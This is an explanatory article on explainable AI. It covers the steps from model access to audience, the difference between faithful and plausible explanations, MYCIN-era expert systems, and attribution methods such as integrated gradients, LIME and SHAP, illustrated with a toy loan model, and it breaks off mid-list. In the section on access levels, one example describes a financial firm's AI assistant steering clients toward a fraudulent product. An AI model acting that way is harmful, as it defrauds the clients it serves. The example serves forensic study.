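# Explaining an AI system: the steps from model access to the audience, and how each can fail

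## The steps from access to audience

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. These systems range from programs that follow hand-written rules to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data and which even their developers cannot simply read. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants and hospitals use them to estimate patients' risk of disease, and the people affected often want to know why the result came out as it did. To explain a result, someone has to gain access to the system, extract information about its behaviour, put that information into a readable form, and get it to an audience that can understand and use it.

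Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use the term "explainability approach" for all the steps and efforts that go into extracting explanatory information from a system and providing it adequately to stakeholders in a given context. A stakeholder is a person with an interest in the system. Explanatory information is whatever someone has obtained from or about the system to help people understand it, even if no one understands it yet. The approach includes providing this information adequately, so a bank that produces a perfect account of its model but never shares it with stakeholders has done only part of the job.

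### A refused loan

A small invented case makes the steps easier to follow. A bank uses a model that reads three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, S is 1 if they have been in their job only a short time, and M is 1 if they have missed a payment; otherwise each is 0. The model computes

risk score = 10 + 20D + 10S + 30(D × M)

and the bank refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant has high debt, a short job tenure and a missed payment. Her score is 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70, so the bank refuses her.

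Because the last term is a product, a missed payment adds 30 points for an applicant with high debt and nothing for anyone else. Real credit models have many more inputs, and some have no formula that a person could understand. The toy version is useful because its whole computation is visible and anyone can check an explanation of the refusal against it.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of what the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) requires of explanations, uses a very similar case. It involves a bank that grants credit when a risk score falls below 0.5, a consultant who works inside the bank, and a customer with no technical training. The study assumes that the bank explains itself voluntarily and truthfully, though it acknowledges that the bank's interests may differ from the customer's. In practice nobody can assume this, because the bank usually decides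 what the customer sees.

### From the system to a satisfied interest

Langer and colleagues describe the process as a chain. An explainability approach provides explanatory information, a person engages with it and comes to understand the system better, and that understanding affects how far the person's interests are satisfied. They call these interests, which include goals, expectations and demands, "desiderata". Context affects both the link from information to understanding and the link from understanding to satisfaction, so the same page of figures may help an expert who has an hour to study it but be useless to a novice in a hurry.

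Langer and colleagues distinguish two sides of a person's interest, the epistemic and the substantial. If the refused applicant wants fair treatment, a good explanation may put her in a position to judge whether the model is fair, which satisfies the epistemic side. The substantial side requires the model to be fair, and an explanation alone can't make it so. Better understanding can even lower trust, as when a loan officer learns under what conditions the model fails and rightly trusts it less. A fall in trust is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has failed.

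The same authors collected more than 100 publications that present XAI as indispensable for satisfying one interest or another. Most only asserted that explanations satisfy that interest, and a minority had tested whether they do.

Other writers cut the process at different points. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, describes three phases for machines that act on their own: generating an explanation, communicating it, and its reception by a person. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) has generation, communication and comprehension, and adds a fourth phase in which the robot adjusts its explanations according to how well they worked. Both schemes begin at generation, which suits a robot built to explain itself. It suits a bank's customer less well, because she may have no way into the model at all. With access counted separately there are five steps:

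- Access is reaching the system or its records, and it fails when nobody who wants the explanation, or who acts for those who want it, can get at the evidence.
- Extraction produces explanatory information by querying the system, computing on its internals or reading its records, and it fails when the result is untrue of what the system computed.
- Presentation is the selection, wording, format and timing of the information, and it fails when sound information reaches people in a form that hides or distorts it.
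- Understanding is what the audience makes of the information, and it fails when a reader comes away with a mistaken idea of the system, or with none.
- Use is the decision or action that follows, and it fails when a reader who has understood the explanation still cannot act on it, or acts badly, as when a loan officer approves what she had good reason to question.

An applicant can come away with a false belief about the model because the letter was false or because she misread an accurate one. The two failures need different remedies. To tell them apart, someone has to check the letter against the model and, separately, ask the applicant what she took it to mean.

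### Why scores are not yet an explanation

Much of the technical work in the field ends in a table of numbers. Calderon and Reichart (2024) argue in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a review of interpretability for language systems, that an explanation requires more. They define an interpretability method as something that extracts insights into a mechanism of a system. An explanation also communicates those insights to stakeholders in terms they can understand, which involves choosing the insights that matter and putting them in context. Their example is SHAP, a popular technique that gives each input to a model a share of the credit for the output. Computing SHAP values counts as a method, and presenting them in a chart with guidance on how to read it makes them an explanation.

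In the loan example, the bank could calculate a figure for each of the three inputs and send the applicant the list. Even if every number were correct, she could not tell whether a high figure counted for or against her, what sort of applicant the bank was comparing her with, or which inputs she could change before applying again. Calderon and Reichart observe that most research on language systems concerns extraction and leaves communication aside, which tends to produce explanations with these gaps.

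A person can see all of a model and still not understand it. In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a decision tree, a model that applies a branching series of simple tests. Anyone can inspect the whole tree, but they may still be unable to tell which variables raised the outcome and which lowered it.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how different methods generate explanations, draws a related distinction using terms from knowledge management. An analyst does "sense-reading" when interpreting evidence about a model and "sense-giving" when giving someone else an account of it. The recipient then has to do her own sense-reading, from a different background, and may take away something the analyst never meant. Zhong calls whether she understands "an empirical question", so somebody has to find out from her rather than by inspecting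 the explanation. This standard rules out the common practice of calling a system explainable because of the software attached to it.

Sometimes a person conveys the explanation, as when a developer studies the model with technical tools and then explains it to a regulator who never interacts with the system. Langer and colleagues point out that the steps then happen twice, since the developer has to understand the model before the regulator can.

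### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard wording for the two properties involved. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

If the bank's letter blamed the refusal on a low income, most applicants would find that plausible, but it would be wholly unfaithful because the model does not use income. Conversely, a letter might tell a low-debt customer that her missed payment had no effect on her score. Many people would suspect a mistake, even though the statement would be exactly true of the formula. Gomes and colleagues describe how training could produce a plausible but unfaithful explanation. In their example, a separate model built to explain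 a self-driving car learns that passengers like to hear about red lights, so it reports one whenever the car stops, although the car stops for rain.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it, and assumes the model based its prediction on them. They also insist that readers' opinions cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would not have needed it. It is less settled what should replace opinion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and have to rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated this difficulty and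 asked for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes-or-no question, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

### When, and how much, an explanation covers

Ante-hoc approaches build the system so that people can read it directly. The usual examples are small decision trees, short rule lists and linear formulas, and the loan formula would count as one. Post-hoc approaches extract information from a finished model that nobody can read, for instance by analysing how its outputs change with its inputs or by fitting a simpler model that approximates it.

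Ante-hoc models seem safer because they don't need a separate explanation procedure, which could misreport how the model works. But Langer and colleagues warn that these models are readable mainly to people with some expertise, and that keeping a model simple can reduce its predictive accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers at first took those weights as a built-in explanation of the output, but later work cast doubt on that.

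Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as this applicant's 70. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how it treats debt across all the bank's applications. Customers and patients mostly want local explanations. Calderon and Reichart expect global ones to suit scientists and business managers, who are looking for patterns. Neither kind can replace the other, since the model's behaviour in one case may not be typical.

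### Three levels of access

The information a person can extract from an AI system depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts three terms for levels of access from security and software testing. Black-box access lets a person submit inputs of their choice and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's internals, such as the probabilities a language model uses to pick its next word. White-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), and the ability to train it further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and other information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

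In the loan case, an outsider with black-box access could submit made-up applications and see which ones the bank refuses. Grey-box access might also show her the risk score behind each decision. White-box access would give her the formula.

"Grey-box" is the least precise of the terms white-, grey- and black-box, so readers learn little from an auditor who reports only grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for access to a deployed system's records, such as its logs and the instructions it was running under, but not to the model's internals. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the company that supplied the model has the weights and training data, and an outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and reaches the least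 certain conclusion of the three. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the levels idealised, because an investigator may well have the weights but not the training data.

The access needed depends on the question. Calderon and Reichart think regulators would prefer methods that need only inputs and outputs, because these work on any model and can show whether it performs equally well for two groups of people. Casper and colleagues object that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in its underlying reasoning. Both can be right, because comparing outcomes requires little access while finding their causes usually requires more.

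### Five parties to one refusal

Langer and colleagues sort stakeholders into five classes. Users operate the system or take its advice. Developers design and build it. Affected parties are subject to its decisions, often without knowing that a system was involved. Deployers decide where to use it, and regulators set the legal and ethical rules. One person can belong to several classes, and each class has subgroups, such as novice and expert users. ISO (2025) takes a similar starting point in a technical specification that describes methods for meeting stakeholders' explainability objectives.

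| Stakeholder | In the loan case | Question about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| User | Loan officer | Is the model right about this applicant, or should I overrule it? |
| Developer | Engineer who built the model | Did it reach 70 in the way I intended, or is there an error in the data or the code? |
| Affected party | Applicant | Why did you refuse me, was that fair, and what could I change? |
| Deployer | Bank's management | Is this refusal lawful, and will staff and customers accept the system? |
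| Regulator | Financial supervisor | Does the model treat applicants fairly, and who is accountable if it was wrong? |

Zhong opens with the applicant's three questions. Even these call for different information, since the reason for a refusal may not be something she can change. The loan officer's question has a longer history in software. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) presented a toolkit called AI Explainability 360 and worked through a credit case with three kinds of audience. For the loan officer, it compared the applicant with earlier customers who had similar profiles and repayment records, which would be of little help to an engineer looking for a coding error.

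The parties also want different amounts of explanation. A regulator may call for openness, while the bank worries that applicants who know the rules will embellish their applications to fit them. In an earlier experiment by Langer and colleagues, people given extra information about an automated hiring system found it more transparent but accepted it less.

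## 1970s to 1990s: expert systems that explained their own rules

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to one case at a time. Its developers write the rules, so they have full access to the system, and anyone who knows the subject can read it. Such a system should be easy to explain, because a developer can have it print the rules it used.

Researchers at Stanford University took that approach in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the part of MYCIN that produced explanations. The researchers expected doctors to accept a program more readily if it could explain its advice, and they tried to let users ask about every part of MYCIN's knowledge and reasoning.

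### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism in the patient's blood. It tried the rules that could settle that goal, and whenever a rule depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal. It settled some goals with further rules and others by asking the doctor. The program recorded all this in a "history tree", in which each node held one goal, the rules tried for it, and the reason any of them failed.

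In one consultation, question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN went one step up the tree and displayed the goal of determining the organism's category, and the rule that connected the question to that goal. The organism already met three of the rule's conditions: it was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection had also started outside the hospital, there would be "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY took MYCIN up another step, to the goal of identifying the organism.

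The HOW command traced the reasoning in the other direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the condition about oxygen, the program displayed rule 27 with its degree of certainty. When the doctor asked about the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN generated its English explanations from the rules themselves. Each rule was built from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had a fill-in-the-blank template, so MYCIN could translate a new rule without anyone writing an explanation for it. This design almost guaranteed that the explanations were faithful. They were also narrow, because the program always interpreted WHY as "how is this information useful?"

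Suppose the bank had built its loan model this way, with a rule that adds 30 points if the applicant has high debt and a missed payment. An applicant who asked why the system included a question about missed payments would see that rule and learn that her answer affected her score. She would not learn why the penalty depends on her debt, because the rule doesn't contain the reason.

### What the rules left out

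Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON that relied on MYCIN's explanations. He had expected the work to be routine engineering, but *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that it was "completely surprising" how little those explanations could help a student.

One of MYCIN's rules barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule included only the age and the prohibition. MYCIN could prescribe correctly without the reason because the causal steps from age to prohibition are the same for every child. A student needs the reason to remember the rule, and an expert can use the reason to tell when an unusual case justifies breaking the rule.

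MYCIN could not explain the order of its questions either. Whoever wrote a rule chose the order of its conditions, for instance placing "the patient has meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", but the program did not record the reason. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which had no medical meaning. If a doctor asked why a question about alcoholism came before one about steroids, the true answer might be that rule 535 comes before rule 543. That answer would be faithful to how the program worked but would teach a student nothing about diagnosis.

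Other conditions only controlled which questions the program asked. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition stopped the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but nothing in the rule showed that it served a different purpose from the alcoholism condition, which was medical.

Clancey calls the missing plan for what to pursue first "strategy" and the medical argument for a rule "support". Between them he places "structure", the categories a plan refers to, such as common and unusual causes of a disease. MYCIN had so little structure that its knowledge base didn't state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

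Adding support is hard because an expert can always break an explanation into smaller steps. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to ideas they already accept, and few people need to be told why black teeth are undesirable. He applied this principle in a program that restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

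Physicians often could not supply the missing reasons for the rules they followed, or gave only tentative ones after a long delay. Some well-known reasons were also false. Medical students learned to picture bacteria eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, but biologists had discredited that explanation.

Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". Years later, he wrote that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

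### Recording why a program was written as it was

Swartout found a similar gap in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous at only slightly more than the useful dose. The program could translate its own code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reproduces its account of a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition. The program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and a doctor had to infer from the last item that the program would reduce the dose.

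In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask aloud any questions they had. He did no formal analysis, but he noticed three kinds of question in the transcripts. Users asked how the program had calculated a figure, which it could explain from its code. They asked for justifications, such as why the dose should be lowered temporarily, and Swartout had to supply these himself. In that case, the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Users were also confused by the program's own questions. One could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal.

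Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, explains why programs lack justifications by comparing them to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. The programmer needs the reasons while writing the code, but the finished program runs without them. To solve this, he had another program write the advisor and record its reasons.

XPLAIN, the resulting system, began with two bodies of knowledge. Its "domain model" held facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm. Its "domain principles" held methods that could apply to any drug. One principle was that if a finding in the patient can cause a danger that the drug can also cause, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN matched this principle against the facts and wrote code to check for two findings, low potassium and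 high calcium. It broke down the general goal of administering digitalis in this way until it reached operations simple enough to run directly, and it kept the whole tree of goals.

When a doctor asked why the advisor needed the potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the principle that had produced the question. It stated the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity, then the danger that low potassium and digitalis both pose, and then that the advisor would reduce the dose if potassium was low. Labels on the steps let XPLAIN leave out the bookkeeping steps. If the doctor then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter explanation and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

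Explanations that programmers write by hand can become false when someone changes the code. XPLAIN avoided this problem by generating both the program and its justification from the same material. The justification accurately described how the program was written, but the advisor did not need it to calculate a dose. The approach also depended on people supplying the right facts and principles, and it did not address the third kind of question, about what the program's terms meant.

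### Follow-up questions

*Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris's report on a project that took this approach further, criticises "one-shot" explanations. A conventional system could present each explanation in only one way, so it had no alternative to offer a user who didn't understand. The system in Moore and Swartout's *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (1989) planned its explanations and recorded what each one was meant to achieve, how it had tried to achieve this, and what it had assumed. It could then use that record to work out what an ambiguous follow-up question referred to, or to elaborate on a point the user had misunderstood. Work on conversational systems based on language models later pursued the same aim.

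Paris's examples come from a program that suggested improvements to Lisp code. It might recommend replacing one command with a more general one because general commands make code easier to maintain. Paris acknowledges that some readers will disagree with this advice, and argues that seeing the reason is critical when they do.

Researchers also began to build user models, which record what a system assumes about the person it is addressing. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, Southwick (1991) holds that an explanation's usefulness depends on what its user expects. A user model can also help a system decide what to leave out. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that explaining something a person already understands may wrongly suggest to them that they don't understand it.

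### A separate account for the reader

*Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) argued that existing explanations were little more than detailed traces, and suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. It proposed producing the explanation by a separate process. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguished the "line of reasoning" that the system followed from the "line of explanation" that the reader receives. The explainer takes some elements of the reasoning and uses other knowledge to reconstruct "plausible connections" between them. If the system's strategy is too complicated for the reader, the explainer can substitute a simpler one.

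Wick defends this by comparing the explainer to human experts, who can't remember every step of their thinking and fill the gaps from textbooks and other knowledge. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why their explanations are good. Reconstruction would also let engineers choose a reasoning method without worrying about its readability. It might expose errors too, because an explainer trying to justify a learned rule could find exceptions that the learning process had missed. Kühn and Birk's *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* applied the approach to manufacturing with a tool that did not rely on the trace at all.

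Because of this freedom, a reader can no longer assume that the explanation is true of the system. Suppose a reconstructive explainer told the refused applicant that she had missed a payment, that people who miss payments often default, and that the bank had therefore turned her down. The missed payment and the refusal are both real, and the link between them is sensible. She cannot undo a missed payment, so she would probably conclude that there was nothing she could do. But under the formula, getting out of high debt would lower her score from 70 to 20, well below the cut-off.

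Wick's "plausible connections" are meant to make an explanation plausible, a quality Jacovi and Goldberg later distinguished from faithfulness. The conflict between plausibility and faithfulness was manageable in expert systems, where a developer could keep the trace and check the simpler account against it. It became more serious once language models began to write explanations of systems that nobody could read.

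### When people consult explanations

Developers spent two decades improving explanations with little theory about why anyone would want them. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, observed that people had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN. They proposed studying how the use of explanations depends on the user's expertise, the type of explanation, and whether the user agrees with the system.

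Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, reviewed experiments, mostly on knowledge-based systems such as expert systems. They concluded that explanations matter to users when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Well-designed explanations improved users' performance, learning and opinion of the system, but people tended to ignore explanations that took too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended tying explanations to the case at hand and either showing them automatically, where this is not intrusive, or putting them behind a link. By this standard, a system is poorly designed if users have to type WHY several times to learn the point of a question.

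The review also draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a good argument needs facts, a general rule, and backing for that rule. MYCIN could display the child's age and the tetracycline rule, but it lacked the backing, which Clancey called support. Gregor and Benbasat expect explanations with such backing to be more persuasive and to produce more trust and agreement. A reconstructed account could be just as persuasive without being faithful.

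### Rules from neural networks

By the 1990s many researchers were working with neural networks, which had no written rules to print. XPLAIN's solution does not work for them because no programmer chose each weight for a reason. Some researchers tried to recover readable rules from trained networks. One method examined each unit in the network to find combinations of inputs that would switch it on. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, treated the network as a black box, submitting inputs and building a decision tree from the outputs.

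The loan model shows how the black-box method works and how it can mislead. The model uses three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight kinds of applicant. A researcher who submitted all eight would see the bank refuse only the two with high debt and a missed payment. She could extract the rule "refuse anyone with high debt and a missed payment", which would match every decision the bank could make. Yet the rule leaves out job tenure, which adds 10 points to the score but never changes the outcome. Researchers commonly judged extracted rules by how often they agreed with the network, so this rule would get a perfect score even though it misdescribes the calculation.

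With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are more than a billion possible applicants. The researcher could try only a small share of them, so the extracted rule might be wrong about the others.

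## 2013 to 2017: extracting reasons from trained models

Researchers can't test a model on every possible input, but they can study how it behaves when they change one input slightly. This became the usual approach after neural networks began to outperform other methods at recognising images. On the 2012 ImageNet benchmark, a standard test of image classification, a neural network had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Yet *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reported "little insight into the internal operation and behavior" of such models. To learn more, the researchers covered part of a picture, ran the network again and checked how the classification changed. If hiding a dog's face greatly lowered the probability that the network assigned to "dog", the face was important to the classification.

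Anyone who can submit pictures and read the results can run this test, but other methods of the period need the model's weights. Most of them produce an attribution, a set of scores that divides an output among the inputs that led to it.

### Gradients

Covering one patch at a time takes many runs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to score every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Training software already works backwards from the output, using gradients to find how each weight should change. Simonyan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and carried the same calculation back to the pixels.

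Their reasoning starts from a simple case. If the network's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. The real score is far more complicated, but close to a particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

score(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of the score at I₀

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (2013) displayed the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour channels as a "saliency map". Because the map leaves out the gradient's sign, it does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

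The maps tended to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to enter a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, and their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a network trained only on image labels, not object positions. The result is weaker evidence about the network's reasons, since a map could cover the object while the network relied on something else.

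In the loan example, suppose the three facts could take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient would be 20 + 30M for high debt, 10 for short tenure, and 30D for a missed payment. For the refused applicant, these are 50, 10 and 30. They add up to 90, although her score is only 70, because the 30 points from the product count once for debt and again for the missed payment. Gradients measure how sensitive the score is to each fact, so an analyst cannot read them as shares of the score.

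Gradients can also miss an input entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the output. If the bank capped its risk scores at 60, the refused applicant's gradients would all be zero for the same reason.

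### Integrated gradients

To avoid flat spots, Sundararajan and colleagues collected gradients along a whole route instead of at one point. The route starts at a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything to explain. They used a black picture for images. Their method, integrated gradients, travels in a straight line from the baseline b to the real input x, averages each input's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far that input has moved:

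IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model, i is the index of one input feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline b to 1 at the real input x. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

The baseline is an applicant with none of the three problems, who scores 10. A fraction α of the way along the line, D, S and M all equal α. The gradient for debt at that point is 20 + 30α, which averages 35 along the line. The gradient for a missed payment is 30α, which averages 15, and the gradient for tenure is always 10. The three attribution scores, 35, 15 and 10, sum to 60, which is the difference between the applicant's score of 70 and the baseline's 10.

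Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of its value. With 20 points, their formula gives attributions of 35.75, 10 and 15.75 for the loan applicant. These sum to 61.5 when they should sum to 60, so the analyst can see the error and add more points.

The calculation requires white-box access and a model whose output changes smoothly. In the loan model, the route passes through inputs that no real applicant could have, such as half a missed payment. The calculation doesn't work on a decision tree, because the tree's output changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero between them.

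Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by the conditions it satisfies, because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or from the effects of testing on unnatural, altered images. One condition is that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get some credit. Plain gradients fail this condition. Another is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use their own rules to pass credit backwards through a network, fail this one. Meeting such conditions does not prove that a given explanation is faithful, and researchers began testing these methods directly in 2018.

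The method did help developers find mistakes. One network, which sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for, sensibly relied on "how many" as a sign of a number, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, the method gave several atoms identical scores even though their neighbours differed, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases, someone who knew the subject could see that the scores made no sense.

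### LIME

An analyst often has no access to the weights, or faces a model with no useful gradient, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for these cases. It needs only black-box access, and it works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into units that a person would recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels.
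2. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random units, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by how similar it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few units, to the recorded outputs.

The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

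where f is the original model, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty rules out any g that uses more than a set number of words. The term L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy of x, z′ lists the units left on in that copy, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight, which is smaller for copies less similar to x. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

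The loan model has only eight kinds of applicant, so an analyst can include them all. If she ignores similarity and weights all eight equally, the best-fitting sum is

predicted score = 2.5 + 35D + 10S + 15M

The slope for debt, 35, is the average of its effect in four situations. Debt adds 20 points for people who haven't missed a payment and 50 for people who have, whatever their job tenure. The fit accounts for about 87% of the variation in scores (R² ≈ 0.87) and puts all eight applicants on the correct side of the cut-off, but it predicts 62.5 for the refused applicant, whose real score is 70. A weighted sum can't represent a product, so it spreads the effect of combining debt with a missed payment over everybody.

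LIME would give more weight to applicants who resemble her. As the analyst narrows the neighbourhood, the slopes for debt and the missed payment rise from 35 and 15 towards 50 and 30, which match the gradients. A very narrow fit is almost exact for the applicant and for people who differ from her in one fact, but it predicts −20 for someone with no problems, whose actual score is 10. Nothing in the model determines how wide the neighbourhood should be, so whoever runs LIME has to decide.

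On real inputs, LIME uses a random sample of the possible combinations. Its inventors considered it fairly robust to the resulting noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that fitting these explanations introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

The choice of units can also prevent an explanation from giving the true reason. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of patches could explain the label. They also warn that if a model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully.

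LIME exposed problems that accuracy figures did not reveal. One program sorted messages from online newsgroups into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" to classify one message, though they have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labeled atheist. On web pages about the two subjects, where such formatting quirks no longer helped, the program's accuracy was only 57.3%.

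In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME highlight the snow, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. Every student saw the explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time. The flaw was also unusually easy to recognise once pointed out.

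### Shapley values

An older method of dividing credit comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the joint winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply his solution to a model, an analyst treats the inputs as players and the output as the winnings. The inputs join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes to the output. The analyst then averages each input's credits over every possible order of joining.

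The loan applicant's three facts can be added in six orders. In the three orders where debt comes before the missed payment, debt adds 20 points and the missed payment adds 30. In the other three, the missed payment adds nothing and debt adds 50. Debt therefore averages 35 points and the missed payment 15. Short tenure adds 10 in every order. The three values sum to 60, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score of 10.

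The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i, n is the number of inputs, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. For debt, the fraction is 2/6 when C is empty, 1/6 when C holds only tenure, 1/6 when it holds only the missed payment, and 2/6 when it holds both. The corresponding changes in output are 20, 20, 50 and 50, and their average, weighted by these fractions, is again 35.

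Shapley's method gives the same figures here as integrated gradients, but the two do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the first input goes from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. On the straight line between those points, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley's method splits the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. They concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

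Several researchers had applied Shapley values to models before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the idea popular under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all explain an output as a base value plus one score for each input. They then proved that only Shapley values have this form and also meet three conditions:

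- The base value and the scores add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy).
- An input that is missing gets a score of zero (missingness).
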